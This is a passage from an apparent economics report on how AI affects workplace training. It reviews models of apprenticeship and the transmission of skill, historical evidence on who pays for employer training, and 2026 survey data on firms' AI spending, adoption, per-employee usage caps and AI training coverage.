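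Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to this bargain. AI can do simple tasks alone, which removes the work that beginners used to offer, but it may also make fully trained people more productive. The key quantity is the "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

In the simplest version of the argument, a novice's work is worth nothing to the firm until it is better than A, the output AI produces alone. The expert would like to start the novice at H/e. If H/A is greater than e, that starting point is already above A, and the expert has no reason to change the plan. If H/A is less than e, the expert has to give away more knowledge at the start, so less remains for the novice to earn. Training then lasts only ln(H/A)/r years, and the expert's return is A × ln(H/A)/r.

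The table applies these formulas to a law firm with a discount rate of 20% a year. The amounts are invented. The firm's return is in today's money, before subtracting salary or hiring costs.

| What AI matches alone, per year | Trained lawyer's output, per year | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300,000 | none | 5 years | $552,000 |
| $60,000 | $300,000 | 5 | 5 years | $552,000 |
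| $150,000 | $300,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $520,000 |
| $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 years | $228,000 |
| $150,000 | $600,000 | 4 | 5 years | $1,104,000 |
| $250,000 | $600,000 | 2.4 | 4.4 years | $1,094,000 |

Above the threshold, training keeps its full length and is at least as profitable as it was before AI. In the second row, the AI does a fifth of a trained lawyer's work and the firm loses nothing, because it would have taught the associate that much for free anyway. Below the threshold, the return on training falls slowly at first and then quickly. A firm that spends $250,000 on recruitment and partners' time for each associate would still hire in the third row but not in the fourth. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) likewise warns that collapse is more likely when bringing in new people is expensive.

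A career path can still survive when the ratio is below e. In the last row the ratio is 2.4, yet the firm earns about twice as much as it did before AI, because a trained lawyer's output has doubled. A ratio of at least e guarantees that training is as profitable as before. Below e, profitability depends on how far AI has raised the value of a trained worker. Rayo describes this in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

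The figures count everything the associate produces as a gain to the firm. If the firm could get the AI's share of that work without an associate, hiring one would add only the rest, and would look less attractive than the table suggests.

The ratio is also hard to measure. Kellogg Insight suggests that a company compare what a highly trained person produces with AI to what AI produces alone, and an earlier version of Garicano and Rayo's paper defined the ratio in much the same way. AI's output alone is easier to observe than the output of a novice who barely outperforms AI, but the two can differ if AI also makes such novices more productive. A firm that takes on a trainee for five years also has to guess how both numbers will change over that time. Improvements in AI during 2026 make the floor especially difficult to predict.

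### Fewer places with the best experts

Garicano and Rayo model one expert and one novice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models a whole economy, in which novices can keep their jobs but learn less.

In Ide's model, people work first as novices and then as experts. They acquire tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that nobody can fully write down, by working beside an expert, and in the next period they are exactly as skilled as that expert was. Each expert combines their skill with N units of routine work. Machines do I of these and novices do the rest, so each active expert hires N − I novices, a number greater than one. The best experts therefore pass their skill to several people, the weakest stop producing, and average skill rises from one generation to the next. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of

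(N − I)^θ,

where θ is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

When automation takes over a further Δ units of routine work, output rises immediately for two reasons. Machines do the work better than novices did, and the novices whom the top experts no longer need go to work for less skilled experts, some of whom previously could not find enough staff to produce. But these novices now learn from worse teachers and later become worse teachers themselves.

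Ide illustrates how large the trade-off can be with an example in which each expert hires 1.7 novices before the change and 1.2 after it, machines are twice as productive as novices, and θ is 0.5. Output jumps by 68% at first, but growth falls from about 30% a period to about 10%. By the third period after the change, output is no higher than it would have been without the new technology, and by the fourth it is 16% lower. Ide's discount factor suggests periods of about ten years, so the loss would take about three decades to appear. The example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, but in it an employer or a government that looked only at output in the first few years would miss the loss.

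Top experts automate too much in this model because novices cannot pay them enough. A novice would accept a very low wage, or even pay a fee, to work with the best expert in the field, since the skill brings a high income later. But novices have no savings and cannot borrow against what they will learn, and wages cannot fall below zero. The expert therefore ignores part of the training's value when deciding whether to automate the work. Ide connects this limit with the competition for jobs at elite firms, noting that McKinsey accepts about 0.6% of applicants, but acknowledges that applicant screening also helps explain such figures. Automation reduces total welfare if the economy places enough weight on later generations, because the loss of future skill then outweighs the immediate gain.

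The result can reverse if AI saves the expert's own time. A partner who spends less time supervising each case can take on more cases, and may end up with more associates in total even though each case needs fewer. Ide finds that places for novices still fall overall when machines are only slightly better than novices, or when supervising novices remains a bottleneck however good the machines become. Ide reads early data on junior hiring as fitting a loss of places better than a gain, although the data do not show where the affected novices went to work. Weak machines are a less convincing explanation for such a loss in late 2026, when vendors sell agents that can work on a problem for days, but limits on senior people's attention may last longer.

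The effect of AI also depends on the kind of work it takes over. In one extension of Ide's model, some routine tasks teach novices nothing, so automating them does not harm learning. Technologies that create new tasks for novices raise both output and growth, because the best experts then hire more novices.

### Firms that compete by building skill

An employer may have its own reasons to keep workers learning. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, study a firm whose AI does a task better than the worker but sometimes fails, so that the worker has to take over. The firm chooses how much of the work goes through the worker instead of to the AI alone, which they call "engagement". Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

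Engagement reduces the firm's output. In one of the paper's numerical settings, AI completes 90% of tasks correctly. If a worker who manages 30% alone engages fully, the joint result falls to 60% while the AI is working. For a worker who manages 80% alone, it falls only to 85%. The employer funds this training through lost output, which no invoice records.

Without engagement, skill erodes. Singh and colleagues cite a study of experienced endoscopists who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. In the model, a worker less skilled than the AI keeps their skill only if engagement reaches

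γ / (φπ + γ),

where γ is the rate at which skill erodes, φ the rate at which engagement builds it, and π the probability that the AI fails. With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, an AI that fails 45% of the time requires engagement of 57% of the maximum. If it fails only 5% of the time, the figure rises to 92%. A more reliable AI gives workers less practice, so the employer has to do more to keep them skilled just as it needs their skill less often.

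When workers cannot change employers, the firm engages its least skilled workers the most. They are furthest behind the AI, so they gain the most from each bit of engagement. The firm also needs its workers to have only enough skill to cope with failures. Highly skilled workers may get no engagement at all, because their skill will still be good enough after some erosion.

The pattern can reverse when two firms compete for the same workers. The model assumes that both pay the going wage for each level of skill, as firms with rigid salary bands might, so they compete mainly through how much workers can learn. Extra skill is worth most to people who are already skilled, because in the model pay rises faster at higher levels of skill. Firms also lose less output by engaging them. Firms therefore shift engagement towards the most skilled workers who are still below the AI's level. The fixed wage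 is a strong assumption, but the main results held in a numerical extension where firms could also offer bonuses.

Becker's problem returns when workers care little about what they will learn. Engagement then attracts few recruits, and workers can still take the skill it builds to another firm, so firms invest no more than a single firm with a captive workforce would, and usually less. In another example, one firm trains its workers fully and an identical firm does no training. Workers later choose again between the two, and the second firm benefits from the skill the first one paid for. It earns 7.732 per worker, about 4% more than the first firm's 7.465. Poaching lowers the first firm's earnings even though both firms offer the same pay.

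### Why the models predict different losers

Garicano and Rayo's model predicts shorter training, or none, in careers where AI alone performs nearly as well as a trained worker. Ide's model predicts that novices will keep their jobs but lose places with the best experts. In Singh and colleagues' model, the least skilled are most at risk where workers can easily change employers. These predictions rest on different assumptions, so evidence that supports one would not necessarily support the others.

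The models differ in who pays for training. In those of Garicano and Rayo and of Ide, novices have only their labour to offer in return for training, so AI hurts them by making that labour less valuable. Loans or grants could help in both models, since a novice with money could pay the expert directly. In the model of Singh and colleagues, the firm pays for the training and expects to recover the cost by having skilled workers to fall back on when its AI fails and by recruiting more easily. A loan to the worker would do little there, because the firm's decision depends on how often its AI fails and on how strongly workers are drawn to jobs that teach them something.

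The models also treat quitting differently. For Garicano and Rayo, the threat of quitting makes experts teach slowly. In Ide's model, all novices move on after one period, so experts never expect to keep them, and the loss comes from the small number of places with the best teachers. In the model of Singh and colleagues, the threat of quitting can make firms invest more, provided workers choose jobs for what they will learn. Choosing jobs this way is easier for a software engineer with several offers than for a carer who needs the job closest to home. Low-paid workers may therefore be likely enough to quit to discourage training, but have too little choice of jobs to reward an employer that provides it.

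The effect of better AI depends on whether workers learn from the AI or from human experts. Singh and colleagues assume that workers learn partly by working with the AI, so they can learn more from a more capable system, and competing firms respond by engaging their workers more. In Ide's main model, novices learn only from human experts, so automating novices' tasks reduces the number of places where they can learn from the best. However, Ide suggests that AI might also pass on tacit knowledge by providing many examples and guidance on demand. If it can, places beside the best experts will matter less, and more of a novice's training will depend on having a good tool and the time to learn from it.

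## What records of employer training show

In theory, employers may sometimes pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere. Researchers can use surveys and business records going back to the 1970s to see how often they do. Nearly all of this evidence predates generative AI, but it is the best guide to how employers will treat AI training, because skill with a widely sold AI assistant is probably about as portable as skill with spreadsheets was.

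Most surveys ask workers or managers to recall the past year's training. *Firm Training*, a research review by Black, Skipper and Smith (2023), found that the results differ widely. In the United States in the mid-1990s, 17% of workers in one survey reported formal training over a year, against about 70% in another, partly because researchers define formal training differently. People also forget training, and only about 56% of those recorded by a US government programme as having taken classroom training mentioned it to interviewers. Estimates of how many workers receive training are therefore unreliable. Comparisons between groups in the same survey are safer, unless some groups forget more than others.

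### How much employers spend

American companies spent $102.8 billion on training in 2025, nearly 5% more than the year before, according to *Training* magazine's yearly industry report, cited in *Who owns employability?* (Cunningham, 2026). Workers who received training averaged 40 hours, down from 47 in 2024. Spending can rise while hours fall if more people receive training or if each hour costs more, and the totals don't show which happened. Cunningham also cites a Pew Research Center finding that nearly half of American workers had no job-related training in 2024.

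In 1995, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected a fuller account of training costs by asking employers and randomly chosen employees at workplaces with at least 50 staff to keep logs. Over six months, employers paid the average worker about $645 for time spent learning, including $420 for informal learning on the job. Instructors and tuition cost about $290 per worker for a full year. Paid time was therefore roughly four fifths of the total, so a training budget that covers only courses and trainers leaves out most of the cost. Black and colleagues put the total at about $3,050 per worker per year in 2022 prices. At that rate, a firm spends about as much on a worker over three years as one year of in-state tuition costs at a public college.

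In Europe, the main source is the Continuing Vocational Training Survey, which is conducted every five years and covers firms with at least ten workers. The latest round is for 2020. In February 2026, Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, published a comparison of the 2020 and 2015 results. According to EPR's summary of that paper, *Trends, Inequalities, and COVID-19 Impact on Vocational Training in Enterprises*, the overall level of training depends largely on small and medium-sized firms. The pandemic makes 2020 a poor year for judging trends, and it was two years before ChatGPT's release.

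Employer training varied widely across Europe in an older round of the survey. In 1999, Danish firms spent 3.0% of their labour costs on training, while Romanian firms spent 0.5%. More than half of workers in the Nordic countries and the United Kingdom took part in employer-sponsored training, compared with fewer than one in ten in Latvia, Lithuania and Romania. However, only 11% of Danish firms answered the survey, and firms that train may have been more willing to reply.

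### Do employers pay for portable skills?

Employers often pay for skills that are useful elsewhere. In a British household survey from the late 1990s, workers described more than 84% of their training as teaching general skills. About 90% of all training was either paid for by the employer or took place at the workplace during working hours. At least 74% of the training must therefore have been both general and supported by the employer.

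Half of the courses meant to improve skills in the worker's current job lasted two days or less, close to the thirteen hours that the earlier example allowed for learning an AI assistant. British employers were willing to pay for two days of portable training, but that is weak evidence that they would have paid for two months.

The best comparison for longer study is PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills from the 2010s. Black and colleagues used it to study full-time, private-sector employees aged 25 to 59. On average across OECD countries, employers helped pay for 57% of the study that led towards a qualification, and in the Netherlands the share was 79%. Tuition benefits are a clear case of paying for general skills, because a college course is useful to many employers. But they were a small part of American firms' spending in the 1995 accounts, at $50 per worker per year.

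Employers seem less willing to pay for training that leads to a certificate. In a 1998 Canadian survey, they helped finance about 35% of work-related programmes leading to formal certification but just over 70% of courses that did not. This fits the theory that recognised certificates discourage employers from paying. But certified programmes were also much longer, at 363 hours on average compared with 39 for the other courses, and some people may have taken them to change jobs.

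Employers can recover the cost of general training if it raises output more than pay. In a 1982 survey, American employers described the training of a recently hired worker and rated the worker's productivity on a scale of 1 to 100. Training averaged 151 hours in the first three months, and training hours were linked five times as strongly to productivity growth as to wage growth. *Who Pays for Training?* (Ma, Nakab and Vidart, 2025) cites later studies, including British and Italian ones, which generally find that training raises productivity substantially more than wages.

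These findings suggest that employers keep part of the return, as in Acemoglu and Pischke's theory. Black and colleagues, however, read a similar result from a later study as indirect evidence that workers cover part of the cost. The 1982 ratings were also employers' own opinions. IZA World of Labor's *Who benefits from firm-sponsored training?* explains that better measures of what firms gain from training are quite recent because data on individual firms are scarce.

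### Why a low starting wage does not prove that the worker is paying

In Becker's theory, workers pay for general training by accepting a lower wage while they learn. If so, jobs with more training should have lower starting wages, but the evidence for this is weak. In the 1982 survey, starting wages had no meaningful relationship with hours of training. A later study, which added a similar survey from 1992, found modest evidence that jobs with more training had lower starting wages, but only after allowing for how complex the job was or how carefully the firm had screened applicants. It also found that workers who received less training than was usual for their job tended to earn more than others in that job, but those who received extra training did not tend to earn less.

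A trainee's low wage can have causes other than the training. Suppose a clerk starts on $18 an hour in a job with training, and another starts on $20 in a similar job without it. The trainee may be paying $2 an hour for the training. But the trainee may also have less experience, work for a less productive firm, or live in a town with few other employers. Any of these could explain the $18 wage even if the job offered no training.

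The comparison can also miss wages that workers give up for training. An able clerk who could earn $22 an hour elsewhere might accept $20 in a job with good training, but would appear to give up nothing when compared with an ordinary clerk earning $20. Such cases are probably common, because firms look for able people to train. In the 1982 survey, employers saw more applicants for jobs with more training, and spent more time on each applicant.

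Payroll records can't show how much a trainee pays for training, because they don't include what the same person would have earned in the same job without it. Ma and colleagues therefore look at which firms train and ask which way of sharing the cost would produce that pattern.

### Which firms train

Ma and colleagues compare countries mainly with a World Bank survey of about 136,000 firms, most of them in low- and middle-income countries, and add data from the European training survey and PIAAC. Together the sources cover more than 100 countries. Larger firms train more at every level of national income. The World Bank data imply that, after adjusting for country, year and industry, a firm with 100 employees is about 25 percentage points more likely to offer formal training than a firm with ten.

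Workers' own reports show the same pattern. In PIAAC, employees of firms with more than 250 staff were 21 percentage points more likely to have taken a course, workshop or seminar in the past year than employees of firms with ten or fewer. The gap remains after controlling for age, education, occupation, industry and wage.

The gap between small and large firms also depends on what the training is for. The table gives the share of European firms that reported formal training for each purpose in 2010.

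| Purpose of training | 10–49 employees | 50–249 employees | 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical or job-specific skills | 67% | 73% | 81% |
| Customer handling | 35% | 44% | 63% |
| General IT skills | 24% | 35% | 55% |
| Management | 26% | 44% | 74% |
| Foreign languages | 11% | 24% | 47% |

Small firms come fairly close to large ones in technical and job-specific training, but they are less than half as likely to teach general IT skills, the category closest to using an AI assistant. Some of this gap may reflect need, since a firm of fifteen people has few managers and may have no foreign customers. The gap is also consistent with small firms worrying more about paying for skills their staff could use elsewhere.

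To find out why firm size matters, Ma and colleagues used records with financial detail. For China, they used the 2005 to 2007 rounds of a yearly survey of manufacturers with sales above 5 million yuan, which recorded spending on training. For Mexico, they used the 2019 economic census, which recorded how many workers each business had trained. They calculated each firm's labour share (payroll divided by sales) and estimated its productivity in several ways.

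Firms that pay out more of their revenue as wages are less likely to train their workers. In Mexico, firms with a labour share ten percentage points higher are about 0.4 to 1.1 points less likely to train. In China, they are about 1.5 to 3 points less likely. (The text of Ma and colleagues' paper gives effects a hundred times smaller, but its tables imply these figures.) When they followed the same Chinese firms over time, the effect shrank to between 0.2 and 1.1 points, so lasting differences between firms probably explain much of the larger gap in China.

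More productive firms are usually more likely to train, but only slightly. A firm that is 10% more productive is at most about 0.4 percentage points more likely to train. Large firms still train more after Ma and colleagues allow for both productivity and the labour share, so something else must also matter. Black and colleagues point to fixed costs. Preparing a course costs much the same for five people as for fifty, and a large firm can more easily cover for staff who are away on training.

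A Canadian survey from 1999 supports the idea that getting started is the main obstacle. Large workplaces were more likely to offer training, but among workplaces that offered any, about the same share of staff took part in small ones as in large ones.

### Four ways to split the cost

Ma and colleagues then built a model of firms that compete for workers and train them in general skills. In simplified form, the firm's expected gain from training is

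p × (1 − β) × g,

where g is the extra output, β the labour share and p the probability that the worker stays.

Suppose a course raises a worker's output by 10% (all figures here are invented). At a small firm, the worker produces $60,000 a year, 70% of output goes to wages, and the worker has a 70% chance of staying for the next year. The course adds $6,000 of output. The firm keeps $1,800 of that if the worker stays, so its expected gain is $1,260. At a larger firm, where the worker produces $90,000, wages take 60%, and the chance of staying is 85%, the expected gain is $3,060. If the course costs $2,000, only the larger firm can expect to recover that within a year. The larger firm loses more output while the worker is in class, but the trainer's fee is the same for both.

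The researchers compared four ways of splitting the costs that arise after hiring, including lost output:

- The firm pays everything and decides how much training to provide.
- The worker pays everything and decides.
- The two choose the amount that is best for them jointly, and share the cost in proportion to what each gains.
- Each pays a fixed share, and whichever side wants less training sets the amount.

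When workers decide on training, alone or jointly with the firm, a higher labour share should lead to more of it, because workers who keep more of the return have more reason to learn and higher wages make them less likely to leave. When the firm decides, a higher labour share should normally lead to less training, as it does in China and Mexico. Ma and colleagues conclude that firms decide and must therefore bear a substantial part of the cost.

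They also fitted each version to US statistics from around 1994 to 2007.

| Who pays | Training time in firms with 100–499 staff, relative to firms with 50–99 | Wage growth over a 40-year career | Wage gain from three months of full-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1.28 | 121% | 20% |
| Worker | 0.95 | 26% | 2% |
| Shared by gain | 0.92 | 24% | 2% |
| Fixed shares | 1.20 | 89% | 6% |
| *US data* | *1.19* | *89%* | |

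Larger firms train more than smaller ones, but they would train slightly less if workers paid or if the two sides split the cost according to what each gains. If firms paid the whole cost, training would have to be implausibly valuable to explain how much of it they do. The version in which each side pays a fixed share fits best, partly because it has an extra adjustable number, which the researchers set to match wage growth. A better test is whether the implied return is realistic. In this version, sixty hours of training raises wages by about 4%, which is within the 3% to 5% that another US study estimated.

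In the best-fitting version of the model, firms pay only 30% of the costs that arise after hiring, and workers pay the other 70%. Firms still decide how much training takes place, because they gain less from it than workers do and so want less. The 30% is inferred from wage growth and training time rather than from observed payments.

In conference slides on an earlier draft of the paper, also titled *Who Pays for Training?*, the economist Josep Pijoan-Mas (2024) pointed out that more productive firms could train more whether firms or workers decide, so the paper's case depends on the labour share. The link between the labour share and training may be less clear than it looks, because firms choose wages and training together. A firm that is unusually good at training may pay more to keep the people it has trained, which would make high wages and training go together even if the firm decides.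 Pijoan-Mas also suspected that much of the training is specific to the firm, since the data include teaching by co-workers. Firms would then have less reason to fear poaching, and the results would be a weaker guide to general skills such as using a common AI assistant.

The 2025 paper offers two more pieces of evidence that firms make the decisions about training. Across European countries, firms train more of their staff where workers are more likely to stay with their employer. But Ma and colleagues predicted job stability from measures of the quality of government, so the result may partly reflect other advantages of well-governed countries. In European surveys of adults, about half of the workers who took part in training had not wanted it. This suggests that employers often choose the training, but it is weaker evidence about who pays.

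### How far to trust the 7% estimate

In the fixed-share model, firms provide on average only 21% of the training that would be best for the economy because, as in Acemoglu and Pischke's theory, they ignore gains that go to others. If the government paid 69% of every firm's training costs, net output in the United States would be 7% higher. Paying 88% of small firms' costs and 65% of large firms' costs would raise the gain only to 8%. US states that subsidise training typically reimburse about half the cost.

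A 7% gain would be very large for a training policy, and the estimate depends heavily on the model. When Ma and colleagues separated workers with and without a college education, the gain from the best uniform subsidy rose to 10%. Their measure of net output subtracts the costs of training and recruitment but not any harm from the taxes that would fund the subsidy. Their US training figures come from the 1995 survey, which left out workplaces with fewer than 50 staff, so the finding that small firms fall furthest short is partly an extrapolation.

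The model also assumes that all training is general and that a British estimate of how fast skills fade applies in the United States. AI skills may go out of date sooner, which would make subsidising them less worthwhile. The model's estimate is stronger evidence that firms train too little than it is of how much a subsidy would add.

### Who gets less

Even at firms that train, some workers receive much less training than others, and the most consistent difference is by education. In 1992, newly hired American college graduates received about 70% more hours of training in their first three months than high-school graduates. In PIAAC, Americans with a college-level qualification were about 10 percentage points more likely than high-school graduates to attend workshops, courses and similar training that doesn't lead to a qualification, after allowing for their jobs and pay. More recently,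 Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found in an eight-country survey that workers without a university degree were less likely to receive training from their employer.

Some of this gap arises because less educated workers work for different employers. In a survey of four US cities in the early 1990s, among workers who received formal training after being hired, college graduates averaged 107 hours and high-school dropouts averaged 42. Most of the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for the kind of job and firm. Larger firms hired better-educated workers and gave more training.

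Across the PIAAC countries, better-paid workers were also more likely to receive training that does not lead to a qualification, which employers usually finance. Study towards a qualification, which workers more often fund themselves, varied little with pay. Black and colleagues conclude that firms pick their stronger workers for training. They also conclude that difficulty borrowing money is not an important barrier in rich countries, which conflicts with the theory that low-paid workers miss out because they cannot pay. But the analysis covers only people with full-time jobs, and they acknowledge that better data on borrowing could change the findings.

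Older workers are less likely to study towards a qualification. In the United States, compared with workers aged 35 to 44, those aged 25 to 34 were 10 percentage points more likely to do so, and those aged 45 to 54 were 6 points less likely. Age made much less difference to shorter training. In a study of ten European countries in the 1990s, training fell with age among men in every country, but there was no strong age pattern among women.

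Having young children reduces training for mothers but not for fathers. Across the PIAAC countries, having a child under six lowered a woman's chance of studying for a qualification by about three percentage points and of getting other training by about five. Paid training time during normal working hours may therefore matter more to mothers than the price of a course.

The evidence that part-time and temporary workers receive less training is weaker than theory would suggest. In the ten-country study, part-time, fixed-term and seasonal workers tended to report less training, but in most countries the differences were small and could have been due to chance. That study left out people who worked fewer than 15 hours a week, and the PIAAC analysis left out all part-time workers, so the workers with the weakest ties to an employer hardly appear in the figures. Studies from Spain, where temporary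 contracts are common, do find that fixed-term workers receive less training. Indeed Hiring Lab describes how this can become a cycle in which employers hold back on training people they expect to leave, and untrained workers have fewer chances to move up.

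## What employers report about AI spending, training and hiring

Older training records suggest that employers often pay for short courses in portable skills, especially at large firms and for better-educated staff. Researchers have since asked firms about AI, and the answers give a fair idea of how much firms spend and which ones use AI, but a much weaker idea of which workers benefit.

### How much firms spend

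In March 2026, economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior executives how much their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and planned to spend in 2026, including software, subscriptions, hardware, worker training and IT support. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports average spending of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and planned spending of $2,068 in 2026, an increase of about 50%. These averages weight firms by number of employees.

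The average is a poor guide to what the typical firm spends. More than half of the firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. The 2026 average would have been $3,108 if the researchers had not limited the influence of the most extreme answers.

A budget of $200 per employee gives a firm with 50 staff $10,000 for the year, enough for 41 standard seats at $240 each or 27 Copilot seats at $360, with almost nothing left for training or support. Many firms must therefore be leaving some staff without a paid tool or relying on free versions.

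AI spending is highest at larger firms and in sectors that depend on specialist knowledge. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026, compared with nearly $900 in manufacturing.

These figures are an imperfect measure of what employers spend on workers' access. They include AI that replaces workers as well as AI that helps them, and a firm could reach a high total by buying hardware for a small technical team. They may also leave out the largest cost of learning, the wages paid while staff learn. The question included worker training, but an executive working from a budget might not count those wages. The thirteen hours of learning in the earlier example would cost $390 in wages, nearly twice what most firms planned to spend per employee on AI overall.

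### Which firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of firms were using AI in early May 2026. Use had grown since December among firms with at least 20 employees, but had not changed significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* (2026) charts later Census data and shows a similar pattern in August, with about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI.

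The share of European Union enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. In 2024 it was still just over 13%, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reported in *AI on the rise among European businesses* (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 2025). The European total looks almost identical to the American one, but Eurostat, unlike the Census Bureau, leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees.

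The table compares small and large firms in three countries. The Irish figures come from the CSO, the national statistics office, and the German ones from *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026), a research note based on Eurostat data.

| Country and date | Small firms | Large firms | All firms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2026 | under 20% (four or fewer employees) | 37% (250 or more) | 19.8% |
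| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% | 57.7% | 20.2% |
| Germany, 2025 | 23.1% (10–49 employees) | 57.0% (largest group) | 26.0% |

Some estimates of AI use are far higher. In a November 2025 survey of American executives, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Part of the difference comes from counting workers instead of firms, since large firms are more likely to use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census figures for the winter of 2025–26 by employment, which raised AI use from 18% to 32%. The remaining gap of 46 points comes from differences in who answered and what they were asked. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used in producing goods or services and began asking about AI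 in any business function, so earlier Census figures are not comparable with later ones (Federal Reserve, 2026). Only about 10% of the businesses the Bureau contacted that winter replied.

Bonney and colleagues also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks. Firms where workers did so account for 41% of employment, while firms that used AI in a business function account for 32%. Firms with at least 9% of employment therefore had workers who used AI but reported no use in any business function. Some of these workers may have had a tool from their employer, but many were probably using a free version or paying for their own.

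A firm can use AI without buying an expensive product for its workers. Firms that buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, are a much more select group. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, linked customer accounts to the finances of US public companies. The median customer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median company without an account. Customers also had more revenue per worker and had invested more in research and administration. Among customers, however, larger companies used the product less per employee. Workers at large firms are therefore more likely to have an employer that buys such a tool, but they may still not have access to it themselves.

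### Caps on what workers may use

In 2026, firms that have bought AI on a large scale have been arguing about how much each worker may use. Under usage-based pricing, a few heavy users can run up very large bills. In June, 82% of businesses reported having had unexpected AI bills (Hale, 2026, *Most businesses say they've been caught out by unexpected high AI bills*). The most enthusiastic firms were spending around $7,500 per employee a month, according to data from the payments company Ramp (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). At one business, a single employee had spent more than $150,000 in a month.

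Some of these firms had encouraged heavy use. Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Amazon had dropped its ranking by June 2026, when *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use. Uber set its limit at $1,500 per employee per month after a senior executive said the productivity gains did not clearly justify the cost. In August Microsoft moved to curb spending by its staff, some of whom had spent $10,000 to $28,000 a month. The median was $300, although that figure covers only a tiny percentage of its workers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use*. Apple lowered an existing cap in November, according to *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026).

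Uber's cap on AI spending allows $18,000 a year per employee, nearly nine times the average American firms planned to spend. Such caps mostly affect people who run agents all day, and the employers imposing them still spend heavily on AI. They impose caps because they doubt the returns on the extra use, not because they fear rivals will poach their workers.

Lower caps could matter more for learning. According to a leaked memo described in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), the consulting firm Accenture pays centrally for $29 of Claude use per person per month, and anything above that needs authorisation and comes out of a project's budget. Some staff had been spending up to $1,000 a month. Accenture denies setting a firm limit and says the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach. Under a system like this, a consultant on a well-funded project can use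 agents heavily, while one between projects, who has more time to practise, may have only the basic allowance.

### Why employers report so much more training than workers do

Employers report far more AI training than workers do. AARP, an American organisation that represents older people, surveyed 1,019 leaders at organisations with at least 50 employees in late 2025, and 83% said their organisation had provided AI training in the past year. Where training was available, it was compulsory for 67% of entry-level employees, 71% of mid-level employees and 63% of senior ones. Three quarters of the organisations that offered training relied on internal programmes, usually ongoing ones rather than single sessions. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey of workers, only 15.9% reported AI training from their employer.

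Both surveys could be accurate, because AARP counted employers and the New York Fed counted workers. An organisation could truthfully answer yes to AARP if it had trained a single department. The New York Fed also included workers at small firms, which AARP left out. In a hypothetical example, 60 of every 100 workers have an employer with at least 50 staff, 83% of those employers offer AI training, and each gives it to a third of its staff. If smaller employers offer none, about 17 of the 100 workers receive any (60 × 0.83 × ⅓).

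AARP's answers on compulsory training make this explanation harder to accept in full. If most organisations require most of their staff to take AI training, coverage should be much higher than a third. The phrase "when it is available" may explain some of the difference, because a course can be compulsory for teams that have the tool and not be offered to anyone else.

Whether workers report AI training also depends on the kind of training. A manager who orders a half-hour video on keeping client data out of chatbots would count it as AI training, but an employee who clicked through it in March may have forgotten it by November, or may not think of it as training. Workers in the older surveys forgot even classroom courses. AARP's finding that most internal programmes are continuing ones is evidence against the idea that employers offer only brief sessions, although a permanently available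 video library might also count as a continuing programme.

AARP's sample also seems unusually keen on AI. It found that 88% of organisations were using AI, whereas about five months later the Census Bureau found that 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and 37% of larger ones were. AARP's exclusion of small firms cannot explain this difference, because these Census figures exclude them too. But AARP did not limit its question to the past two weeks, as the Census Bureau did. It also surveyed people with influence over workforce or strategic decisions, who may know of more AI projects than whoever answers the Census survey. These respondents may also view the programmes they run favourably. Of those AARP surveyed, 64% considered decision-makers highly knowledgeable about AI, and they rated employees lower.

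The 83% is therefore best read as the share of larger organisations that have made some effort to teach AI, and even for that it is probably too high. It is not evidence that anywhere near 83% of workers have had paid time to learn. Most firms planned to spend $200 or less per employee on AI of every kind, which is another reason to doubt that paid training was that widespread.

### Which workers the employer covers

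Employer surveys normally treat each firm as one case, so a firm that gives agents to ten engineers and nothing to two hundred clerks counts as an AI user, just like a firm that equips everyone. Average spending per employee has the same problem, because an average of $500 could mean $500 for each person or $5,000 for one in ten.

Only 38% of employers told AARP that at least three quarters of their employees used AI in daily work, and 22% said the same of their employees aged 40 and over. These are managers' estimates of use, and they don't show why some workers don't use AI. Those workers may lack a licence, permission or training, or may not need it.

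Usage records don't rely on managers' guesses. Chatterji and colleagues matched users' job titles to their activity six months after each firm had bought ChatGPT Enterprise. At the average firm, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly active users, executives about 10%, and early-career workers and trainees 7%. The early-career users sent the most messages, eight or nine more a week than the average active user at the same firm.

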